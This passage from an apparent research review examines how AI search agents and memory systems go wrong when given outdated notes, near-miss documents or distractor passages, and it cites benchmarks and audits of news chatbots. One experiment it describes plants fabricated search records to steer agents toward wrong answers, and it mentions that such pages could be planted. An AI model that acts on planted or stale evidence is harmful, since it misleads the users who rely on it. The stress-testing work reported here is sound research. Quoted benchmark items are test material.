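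Llama also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so the label often reflected a general tendency to call recommendations superseded. The labels and answers also came from separate prompts. Both facts weaken the evidence that Llama knowingly misused outdated recommendations. Qwen separated the two groups sharply, labelling 76 of the outdated recommendations as uncertain and 86 of the current ones as current. But the outdated documents carried earlier dates, so Qwen may have been responding only to a document's age.

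Whether the model's inference or the prompt is at fault depends partly on what the model knows. The dates-only prompt in the 50-reversal test did not include a rule for when the evidence stopped applying. A model that had never learned of the change could not infer it, but still had to choose one of the two answers. The missing end date explains the failures when a model did not know of the change, and the large models' near-perfect results with a stated end date support this explanation.

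Missing knowledge probably does not explain all of these failures. Across the four subjects of the full benchmark, Llama 70B gave the current answer without a document for 70% to 75% of the questions, yet it switched on only 14% of the reversals when given dates alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model may be able to give the current answer but not the date it replaced the old one. A clearer test would use only reversals that the model can date correctly when asked directly. If it still followed the outdated document on those, the problem would be that it fails to apply information it can recall.

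## What happens when the evidence is true but answers a different question?

Unlike outdated evidence, neighbouring evidence never supported the right answer. A model that gives Tarnwell Outlet's 14-day limit as Tarnwell's has extracted the limit correctly but applied it to the wrong company.

Zhang and colleagues call this failure lazy grounding. An agent finds the answer to a closely related question and gives it to the user without checking that the details match. They tested three search agents on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Every agent made this mistake on every benchmark, in 5% to 36% of runs.

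### Changing a question so that its answer changes

The method is to take a question with a known answer and change one detail. One such question is how many studio albums the Argentine singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, inclusive. The answer is three, but it becomes two if the period starts in 2001. A page that gives two albums for 2001–2009 is therefore true but doesn't answer the original question.

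Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to produce such pairs in four steps:

1. The model proposes three possible edits, such as moving a date by a year, narrowing the scope, reversing a relation or asking for a different attribute of the same thing.
2. It writes the new question and its answer, keeping as much of the original wording as it can.
3. A separate check accepts the rewrite only if the new answer has support, the original answer is no longer correct, and the new question has a single definite answer.
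4. For each test question, the pipeline then creates ten records that look like search results. One uses the rewritten question and nine paraphrase it, but all ten give the same answer. An agent that opens a record sees a longer page that repeats the answer several times.

For each search, the system pools the records with the real results from Google, ranks everything by similarity to the agent's query and returns the top ten, so a record is not guaranteed to appear. For one benchmark, BrowseComp+, the system uses a fixed local collection instead of Google. The researchers kept the records off the public web, where they could have contaminated later tests.

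Three people checked 40 of the rewrites. All 40 new answers were wrong for the original question, as intended, but the checkers could confirm only 34 as correct for the rewritten question. Some of the supposedly true records may therefore be false.

### How often the agents adopted the neighbouring answer

The agents were Tongyi DeepResearch (an open model from Alibaba), GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with the same search tools. Each answered every question three times without the added records and three times with them. The table shows percentages, and its last two columns split adoption by whether the agent was right without the records.

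| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy without records | Accuracy with records | Adoption | Adoption, first right | Adoption, first wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | XBench | 69.3 | 52.0 | 27.0 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| Tongyi | GAIA | 66.0 | 57.3 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 24.5 |
| Tongyi | BrowseComp+ | 27.0 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 28.4 | 39.3 |
| Tongyi | Humanity's Last Exam | 28.7 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 25.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | XBench | 65.0 | 52.7 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 30.5 |
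| GPT-5 mini | GAIA | 59.0 | 53.3 | 22.0 | 14.7 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | BrowseComp+ | 31.7 | 22.0 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | Humanity's Last Exam | 30.7 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | XBench | 74.3 | 71.0 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 62.3 | 57.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BrowseComp+ | 43.0 | 52.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 46.7 | 44.7 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 16.9 |

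Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The largest loss was 17.3 points, for Tongyi on XBench. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so five of the eleven losses could be due to chance. The other six have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, as does the one gain, Gemini's on BrowseComp+.

In nine of the twelve pairs, adoption was more common when the agent had first been wrong. An agent that has not found the right answer has less reason to reject a plausible alternative. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) supports this with a different design that puts a wrong hint in the prompt. The hint made four of five models more likely to give the hinted answer when the supplied passages did not settle the question, but none of 180 responses repeated the hint when the passages did settle it. The main test used only nine questions, and it tested hints rather than documents,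 but the result suggests that neighbouring evidence is most harmful when decisive evidence is missing.

The lazy grounding experiment probably overstates how much the mismatch alone reduces accuracy. The search tool returns only ten results, so each added record that appears among them displaces a real one, which might have contained the right answer. A comparison with ten unrelated records would separate the two effects. Adoption is a more direct measure, but it also includes runs in which the agent would have made the same mistake without the added records. Ordinary searches are unlikely to return ten pages that closely paraphrase the user's question and agree on a wrong answer, although somebody could plant such pages.

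### Copying an answer, following it or using it as a clue

On the Mercedes Sosa question, GPT-5 mini adopted the neighbouring answer, two. Tongyi noticed that the record covered 2001–2009, checked the list of albums against the original dates, and answered three.

Tongyi did worse on a question about a person who trained as a surgeon and later published a berry compote recipe. It first correctly identified her as Casey Means, but the added records answered a question about her brother, and Tongyi then returned his name, Calley Means, instead.

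Neighbouring evidence can also cause errors that the adoption measure does not count. In another question, the correct answer was a chemical's PubChem identification number, 4192, and the added records gave its molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi correctly treated this figure as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's number, 160966. This error does not count as adoption because Tongyi did not return the neighbouring answer, 325.8.

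Sometimes the records provide a useful clue. One BrowseComp+ question asked for the protagonist of a video game that a certain company had adapted for an early console. Without the records, Gemini identified the wrong company and gave the wrong character. With them, it used the game's title, *Venture*, to find the protagonist, Winky. Removing all neighbouring evidence from a search would therefore remove useful leads too. The successful runs used the evidence as a lead but kept to the original question. Instructing an agent to work this way reduced adoption of the neighbouring answer but did not eliminate it.

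### When and how the evidence appears

Zhang and colleagues also varied when Tongyi saw the evidence and in what format. When they placed a record at the top of the results early in the search, Tongyi adopted its answer in 9% of runs, compared with 10% in the middle and 15% late in the search. On a separate set of 100 GAIA questions, Tongyi adopted the answer in 23% of runs when the record had a marked answer field and in 19% when it was ordinary prose. These differences amount to six and four questions out of 100, so chance could explain both. The prose result still shows that the failure does not depend on a question-and-answer format.

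In the GAIA test, Tongyi's accuracy was 60% without the records and 59% with the answer-field version, yet it adopted the neighbouring answer on 23 questions, ten of which it had first answered correctly. Since accuracy fell by only one point, Tongyi must have corrected at least nine other answers. A useful clue or ordinary variation between runs may have caused those corrections.

In another test, Tongyi received ten records that came either from one rewritten question or from several with different answers. Adoption was 20.2% with a single rewrite and 15.0% with several, again a small difference. Accuracy differed much more, at 49.5% with a single rewrite and 73.0% with several, possibly because ten matching records look like agreement between sources, while conflicting ones prompt the agent to keep checking.

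Agents also differ in whether they open the pages. On XBench, the added records appeared in the search results in all 100 runs that the researchers examined for Tongyi and for Gemini. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini in only 2. Tongyi also adopted the neighbouring answer far more often, as the table shows. Opening a page may increase adoption because the page repeats the answer. However, the two models differ in other ways, and opening a page may only be a sign that the agent has already lost track of the question. Gemini probably took most of its few neighbouring answers from the short extracts in the search results.

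### How distracting is a passage that doesn't contain the answer?

Neighbouring evidence is one kind of distractor. Researchers have studied distractors more broadly by asking whether a passage can mislead a model simply by being close to the topic. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured this separately for each passage. They gave a model a question *q* and a passage *p* that does not contain the answer, and told it to decline if the passage did not answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

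DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(the model declines | *q*, *p*).

Suppose a model gets the question about Tarnwell's refunds along with a page about Tarnwell's delivery times. If the probability that it declines to answer is 0.3, the page has a distracting effect of 0.7. The measure also counts a correct answer from memory as a failure to decline, so Amiraz and colleagues use it to compare passages for the same question rather than as an error rate.

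They then tested whether a passage's distraction score predicts real errors. Seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered questions with a passage that contained the answer, and were correct 79% to 84% of the time. Adding a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Adding one that scored above 0.8 lowered it by about 6 to 11 points, including 5.9 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model. The most distracting passages were largely the same across models, so the effect depends substantially on the passage itself.

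The researchers had a language model write four kinds of misleading passage. The least distracting kind covered a related fact, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own. The most distracting kind gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer that the answer was uncertain. For example, when asked which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again", the small model Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though one passage in its prompt called that a popular but mistaken answer and another supported the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

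Differences in study design may explain why the birth-date passages, which resemble neighbouring evidence, had a weaker effect than the lazy grounding results would suggest. Zhang and colleagues built their records around a near copy of the question and repeated the answer across ten of them. The instruction to decline also gave the models in the earlier study a reason to check whether the passage answered the question.

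### Similar documents and random ones

Extra documents also make the context longer, which could itself cause errors. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of similar topics, using 270 questions about long real documents. They added either two or four documents that covered a similar topic but did not contain the answer, or the same number of random documents of similar length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

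| Model | Source only | Two similar | Two random | Four similar | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

GPT-5 mini did worse with similar documents than with random ones, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two-document and four-document results (*p* = 0.016). The other models showed no consistent difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and the prompts with similar documents were slightly longer, by about 11% with two documents. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that similar documents hurt performance beyond the effect of prompt length.

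In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets, adding a random document, a random chat history or a misleading text a language model had written for that question. The misleading text did the most harm on average to each of the seven models, lowering their combined scores by 30% to 81%. Random documents lowered them by 8% to 64%.

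These percentages are relative drops in a harmonic mean, a type of average that one very low score can pull down sharply. The 81% drop is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average over the 11 datasets fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of about 45%.

The results also vary greatly between datasets. On MultihopRAG, which requires evidence from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84% to 33% with the misleading text but only to 81% with a random document. On SealQA, another retrieval dataset, neither addition lowered its accuracy by more than two points. Random text can sometimes do more harm than misleading text. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MultihopRAG fell from 70% to 41% with a random document, but only to 63.3% with the misleading text. The average effect was much larger than in MUDDLE,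 perhaps because each distractor was written for its question instead of being a real document on the same topic, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

### How near-misses reach the model

Amiraz and colleagues found that, among passages without the answer, those that search systems ranked higher were more distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, made the wrong passages near the top even more distracting. A wrong passage that a better search system ranks highly usually resembles the right one more closely.

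Collections of near-identical documents are especially difficult. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements, which share most of their wording and differ mainly in names, dates and a few terms. More than 95% of the passages returned came from the wrong agreement. The right agreement could still have appeared in more than 5% of searches, since a search that returned one passage from the right agreement and 19 from others would also have a mismatch rate of 95%. In one example, the first result for a question about the company Evelozcity's agreement was the heading of a different firm's agreement.

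Part of the problem arises when the system cuts documents into passages. A clause about confidential information may not mention the company whose agreement it belongs to, and a passage from Tarnwell Outlet's page might include only the 14-day limit for returning goods. Neither the search system nor the model can then identify the company. When Reuter and colleagues added a short summary of the whole document to each passage, the mismatch rate roughly halved.

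Even when the full text is available, similarity search can rank the wrong item above the right one. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched 117,088 mathematics problems for the equivalent of a given problem. The benchmark includes near-misses that keep the wording but change the mathematics. In one case, a problem identical to the query except for a reversed inequality scored 0.860 for similarity. The true equivalent, which used different variable names, scored 0.821 and came fourth. When the equivalent problem was heavily reworded, neither of the two search models ranked it first in 500 searches. Between 84% and 98% of the wrong first results were near-misses planted for that query, so the failure rates come from a benchmark designed to cause this error.

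Text that answers a different question doesn't always lead a model to a wrong answer. Rashid and Kellis also gave a model 210 mathematics problems, either with a similar-looking but unrelated problem or with the right problem and its solution. The model's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Nearly all the answers it finished were correct, and most of its failures came from running out of space, so the added text had little opportunity to help or harm.

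The same crowding affects stored conversations, where many records mention the same people and events. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *NEAR*, reduce it by removing what a record has in common with its neighbours. If **z** is the record's vector and **c** is the average direction of the most similar records, scaled to length 1, the remainder is

**r** = **z** − (**z** · **c**) **c**.

The search then combines the original similarity with the similarity of these remainders, so distinctive details count for more. With one search model, this raised the accuracy of answers about a set of long conversations from 62.7% to 72.3%. The same model wrote the answers in both cases, so the gain came from giving it better records.

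### In what ways can a case fail to match?

A document can differ from the question in many ways, and experiments have covered some much better than others. The examples in the table are invented.

| What differs | Example of a mismatch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Tarnwell Outlet's limit for Tarnwell's | Reuter and colleagues tested the search step; Zhang and colleagues included such changes among others |
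| Period | sales in 2024 for sales in 2025 | Zhang and colleagues included such changes among others |
| Version | the 2023 policy for the 2025 policy | Ahmed and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues tested it directly |
| Attribute | the time limit for exchanges instead of refunds | Zhang and colleagues included such changes among others |
| Jurisdiction | the refund rules of another country | no separate test among these studies |
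| Population | the adult dose of a medicine for a child | no separate test among these studies |
| Unit | working days for calendar days | no separate test among these studies |

Zhang and colleagues report all kinds of rewrite together, so their rates do not show whether a changed year is harder to notice than a changed entity. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both, from tests of 17 models on filings from 43 companies. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that followed one company over several years than on questions about a single document, and 14.35% lower on questions that compared companies. Confusion between years and between companies contributed to the errors. But these questions also required the models to combine more passages, so the drops in accuracy do not measure the effect of mismatch alone.

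A date in a document may refer to something other than the document itself. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a system that was asked for the year of a company's governance report. The system retrieved passages from the right report, but none gave the year of publication, and its answer mentioned 2018 and 2021, the years of events discussed in the text.

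The missing tests matter most in law and medicine. A rule can be current and correctly quoted but come from the wrong country, and a treatment guideline can be right for adults but dangerous for children. Reuter and colleagues note that legal meaning depends heavily on jurisdiction, but their documents came mostly from common-law systems such as those of England and the United States.

A model that handles one kind of mismatch correctly may still fail on another. When Gemini 3 Flash had to find how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, it ignored records with the 2023 figure and answered correctly. But when it had to find the database number of an order of fungi, it gave the number for a family within that order.

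## Do agents act on stored notes that are out of date?

Agents often act on old notes, even when the same prompt contains a newer note about the same thing. A model does not retain information between conversations by itself, so the software around it saves facts as short notes and searches them later. These notes are the agent's memory, which is separate from the model's parametric memory.

Suppose Tarnwell's support assistant saved "refunds within 60 days" in 2023 and "refunds within 30 days" in 2025. If the software only adds notes, it now holds both. Both match a question about the refund limit roughly equally well, so a similarity search may return either first. Unlike a web page, which usually has a title and a publisher, a note like this may have no source or date.

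### The same first result, different answers

*StaleBench* tests stored notes using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office. The current version of each fact is determined from Wikidata, which lists the years in which each value was valid. The reported results cover 468 of the facts. Each memory system passed its five best statements to a separate reader model, either Qwen 2.5 14B or the larger GLM-4.6, which answered the question.

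Reordering the best matches by date put the current statement first in 92.5% of searches, about twice as often as similarity search alone. But Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, and GLM's rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Comparing two memory policies, the rules for what a store keeps and returns, helps explain this. Both policies identified the person or organisation in the question and ranked the statements about it from newest to oldest. For each of the 468 questions, both returned the same statement first. However, one kept every old version, while the other overwrote a statement when a newer version arrived. The table gives percentages.

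| Measure | Keeps old versions | Overwrites them |
|---|---|---|
| Current statement ranked first | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Current and old versions both in the top five | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen correct, no dates shown | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| GLM correct, no dates shown | 68.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen correct, years shown | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GLM correct, years shown | 95.7 | 97.2 |

Without dates, the policies differ by 65.6 points for Qwen and 29.5 for GLM. This can happen because the reader receives all five statements, not just the first, so under the first policy it might see "30 days" followed by "60 days" and have to choose between them. Most of the facts had only two versions, so a random choice would be right about half the time. Qwen did worse than that, probably because it favoured statements later in the list. When the author reversed the order of the date-sorted statements, Qwen went from 22.9 points below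 plain similarity search to 13.9 points above it.

The author calls the second row of the table contamination. It reveals a problem that the first row misses, but deleting the current fact can also lower a store's contamination. The measure therefore needs a check that the store still contains the right answer.

Showing the years nearly eliminated the difference, so the readers could resolve the contradiction when they had correct dates. The cases were simple, with statements written from templates and questions that always gave the full name.

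Memory software can also lose track of an update. Graphiti, an open-source memory library, marks a stored fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it. In a smaller test on 150 facts, it did this 157 times for 179 replacements, but its default search did not use these marks. The search returned the current version first for 34.7% of questions, compared with 46.0% for plain similarity search. Putting the valid facts first raised Qwen's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%. The later of two tested versions of Mem0, another library, no longer replaced old notes when it saved new ones, and it turned 329 statements into 857 notes. This test used a single reader model.

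### Swapping one unrelated fact for an old one

An old fact might do harm simply by adding text to the prompt. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* by keeping the amount of text constant. They used 74 questions about facts that had changed once, and gave the model four numbered statements with each question. One version contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old fact. The prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones.

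Both models answered every question correctly when the prompt contained an unrelated statement of similar length to the old fact. With the old fact present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, even though the prompt included a rule for choosing between the versions. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old value.

Age may not be the main reason, however. The benchmark's updates are invented and often contradict well-known facts, so the old value often matched what the model had learned in training. In one case, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. Asked about the capital of France, Qwen 2.5 gave the invented answer, Harare, but added "Paris", although none of the four statements named Paris. The scoring counted this as correct. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge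 that a test with unfamiliar names would be needed to separate the effect of an outdated fact from that of a familiar one.

As the average number of statements returned by the search rose from about 4 to 34, Qwen 2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%. The results always included the latest fact, along with the old version of every fact that had changed. The extra statements seem to have made the already difficult choice between old and current facts harder.

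### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant which of its notes to discard. A user who once told it that they cycle to work may mention months later that they have broken a leg. An assistant planning their commute should infer that they have stopped cycling, even though they didn't say so.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. Suppose an old message supports a belief *v* about some aspect of the user's life. A later message *m* creates an implicit conflict if, together with ordinary knowledge *K*, it implies that the belief no longer holds:

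*m* ⊨<sub>*K*</sub> ¬*v*,

and no message explicitly corrects the belief. In half of their 400 scenarios, both messages concern the same thing, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as with the broken leg and the commute.

Language models wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed them. Each pair of messages sits in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in all. There are three queries per scenario, or 1,200 in total:

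1. A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
2. A request with a false premise assumes that it does, such as a request for a new cycling route because the user enjoys the daily ride.
3. An everyday request mentions neither message but depends on the change, such as how the user should get to a meeting tomorrow.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first number in each pair is for changes to the same thing, and the second is for changes that affect something else.

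| Model | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models and memory systems tested, but even it often failed to act on changes that it could identify when asked directly. Its accuracy was much lower when a request was based on the old belief. Users often make such requests, although seldom ones as obviously outdated as asking for a cycling route with a leg in a cast.

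A model can give a wrong answer on this benchmark without having adopted the old belief. It also fails a direct question if it claims not to know, and an everyday request if its answer is too vague. A language model scored the answers and agreed with people on 95.8% of the 240 that were checked. Among the 80 everyday requests in that check, it rejected seven answers that people accepted and accepted none that they rejected, so those scores may be slightly low. Some of the inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, which could also happen on a trip.

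The long history doesn't explain every failure, because models also failed when a memory system had retrieved the new information for them. LightMem, a memory system tested with the small model GPT-4o mini, stores notes and passes the 20 best matches to the model. These matches included the new information for 77.5% of direct questions, but the model still answered 56.1% of those questions wrongly. For requests with a false premise, it failed on 99.0% of those where the matches included the new information.

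In one example, the model correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources as if the user still lived in Seattle, it gave advice about Seattle. The old note ranked first in that search, while the best note about Austin ranked tenth. When new information arrived, the old note was among LightMem's three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that checks old notes when new information arrives, and it scored 68.0% with the same small model.

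### When an old note looks new

A note's date and label can also affect whether a model follows it. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), Hu and Ramachandran tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote two suites of short scenarios, 300 in total, in which the model chooses one of three actions.

In the Benefit suite, the models need the stored note, for example to book a user's usual airline. When the note was out of date, they followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. But they had no other information, so even a careful person might have done the same.

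The Safety suite is a better test because the prompt also includes the current value. In one scenario, the calendar shows a meeting in Room B while an old note gives Room A. The right choice is always Room B. The calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, labelled as current. The models did not call a live calendar tool, so the results may not carry over to an agent that looks up the value itself.

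The researchers report how often a model adopts the old value, which they call reliance, separately from how much the note changes accuracy. In the Benefit suite, the 8B model always followed the old note, but accuracy fell by only 37 points because the model was mostly guessing without a note. In the Safety suite, it was always right without a note. Its accuracy there fell by 100 points in the hardest version of the test, where it always followed the old note because changes such as a newer date made the note more convincing. The table gives reliance in percent, from an unaltered old note to the most convincing one.

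| Model | Plain old note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19 | 48 | 43 | 63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 43 | 45 | 72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 9 | 83 | 93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 2 | 94 | 100 |

Hu and Ramachandran tested all 16 combinations of four cues to find out which cues mattered. The effect of a cue is the average reliance in the eight combinations that include it, minus the average in the eight that don't. The next table gives these effects in percentage points.

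| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label "notes" | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A later date misled the two larger models most. A one-day difference was enough, and a longer gap added little. But these are averages, and the cues interact. When the old note kept its label, the sudden rise in reliance disappeared.

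Date also had a strong effect on two of the three Llama models tested. Placing the old note first did not make the smallest Llama model more likely to follow it, so the effect of order may be particular to Qwen. The problem also occurs with documents. The 0.6B model followed the same wrong item in 62% of cases when the researchers presented it as a document and in 31% when they presented it as a memory. For the 8B model, both figures were below 4%.

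Following the newer date is often sensible. Somebody who sees a calendar entry from Monday and a note from Tuesday might reasonably trust the note. The test counts this as an error because the calendar is authoritative in every scenario. The result shows that a wrong date can mislead a model that relies on dates, although relying on dates helped the readers in *StaleBench* when the years were correct. Shuffling the timestamps in *StaleBench* also removed the benefit of sorting by date. The current statement then came first in 48.4% of searches, down from 92.5%.

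Such errors could arise in practice if software records when it saved a note instead of when the fact in it became true. Mem0, for example, returns only the times when it created and updated each note.

### Do larger models do better?

The studies give different answers, partly because they test different abilities. In the tests by Chao and colleagues, which required models to find a remark in a long history and work out what it implied, Qwen3.5 27B scored about twice as high as Qwen3.5 9B. Both models still failed almost every request with a false premise.

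In the Safety suite, the larger Qwen3 models resisted an ordinary outdated note but were more vulnerable to one with a later date. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models read such cues more accurately, so correct cues help them but wrong ones mislead them. In a separate check, the larger models did read the dates correctly. The models also differ in their training, so size may not have caused the change. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not have the same weakness.

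Comparisons between families are even harder to interpret. Qwen3 14B lost far less accuracy than Qwen 2.5 7B when Poikarayil and colleagues added an old fact, but it is also from a newer generation. GLM-4.6 handled undated contradictions better than Qwen 2.5 14B, but it also answered more questions correctly without any statements (24.4% compared with 8.8%). Llama 3.3 70B scored well below the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B on implicit conflicts, so size alone does not reliably predict performance.

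A larger model can also do worse at writing the notes. *StaleBench* tested an earlier version of Mem0 whose standard instructions ask the model to save facts about the user. GLM-4.6 followed them literally and saved nothing from 307 of 329 statements, because those statements were about other people. The smaller Qwen 2.5 14B skipped only three. When the author changed the instructions to include facts about anyone, 80.7% of answers were correct with GLM's notes and 67.3% with Qwen's.

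## Does it happen in products people use?

Widely used AI products give answers that are outdated or correct only for a neighbouring case. The main audits don't measure how often this happens, because they count these mistakes together with others. They also rarely show whether a mistake came from a retrieved page or from the model's memory.

Researchers in a lab can rerun a question without the document, but someone auditing a commercial product usually sees only the question, the answer and any links.

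### News assistants

The most detailed evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

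They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems. But the 20% also includes altered quotations, invented details and misread sources, so it doesn't measure how often answers were outdated.

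The true figure could also be higher, because journalists may have recorded some outdated answers as context problems. When asked what NATO does, Copilot relied on a 2022 video and a 2014 article, and the Italian broadcaster Rai objected that the answer lacked context about NATO and Ukraine.

The cited sources sometimes indicate where an outdated answer came from:

| Answer | Source cited | Probable origin |
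|---|---|---|
| Copilot: a bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | a BBC article from 2006 | the outdated article |
| ChatGPT: Francis is Pope | a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle and an irrelevant Wikipedia page | unclear: an old page or memory |
| Gemini: Francis is Pope | none | unclear: an old page or memory |
| Copilot: Francis is Pope, and he died on April 21, 2025 | the Dutch Wikipedia page about Francis | unclear, but not a lack of current evidence |
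| Gemini: Trump's re-election is still only a possibility | a White House page with the correct information | not the cited page |

The bird flu answer is the clearest case of a product using outdated evidence. The article was genuine, but its claim was nearly 20 years old. Copilot's answer about the Pope has a different cause. Francis had died less than six weeks earlier, so Copilot probably took the date from a recently updated page, but still named him as the current Pope.

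Questions about changing facts caused particular trouble. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll that was accurate when first reported can be wrong a week later.

Some answers about the earthquake also used a neighbouring figure, the United States Geological Survey's early forecast of possible deaths. The forecast concerned the same earthquake, but only the final count could answer the question. Several assistants mentioned the forecast, and Gemini wrote that the survey had estimated the toll could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that the forecast gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

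The design of the study may have affected these results. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could have led the assistant to an old article when a newer one existed elsewhere. The broadcasters also lifted any technical blocks on their sites during the test. Journalists at different broadcasters may have judged answers by different standards, since the share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% to 40% between broadcasters.

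The products have changed since then. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025, although the questions and some of the product versions differed.

### Asking again over time

More recent tests show that chatbots still make such mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its fact checks. Multiple models gave misinformation both times.

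A chatbot could not have found Full Fact's correction before it was published. A chatbot that repeated the claim afterwards had failed either to find the correction or to use it, and an outside tester can't tell which. Most of this is also a different problem from outdated evidence, because a fake image was never accurate. People who spread falsehoods deliberately don't always succeed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked state-backed false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

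In a second project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

Several models also confused jurisdictions. The four nations of the United Kingdom have different rules on some matters, but these models gave one nation's rule as if it applied to the whole country. Laboratory studies have rarely tested this kind of mismatch separately. Full Fact shows that it occurs in real products, but the error might come from a page about England, from the model's memory or from an attempt to keep the answer short.

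TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several cases:

- Several chatbots said that asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, a rate that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.
- On September 15, 2026, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
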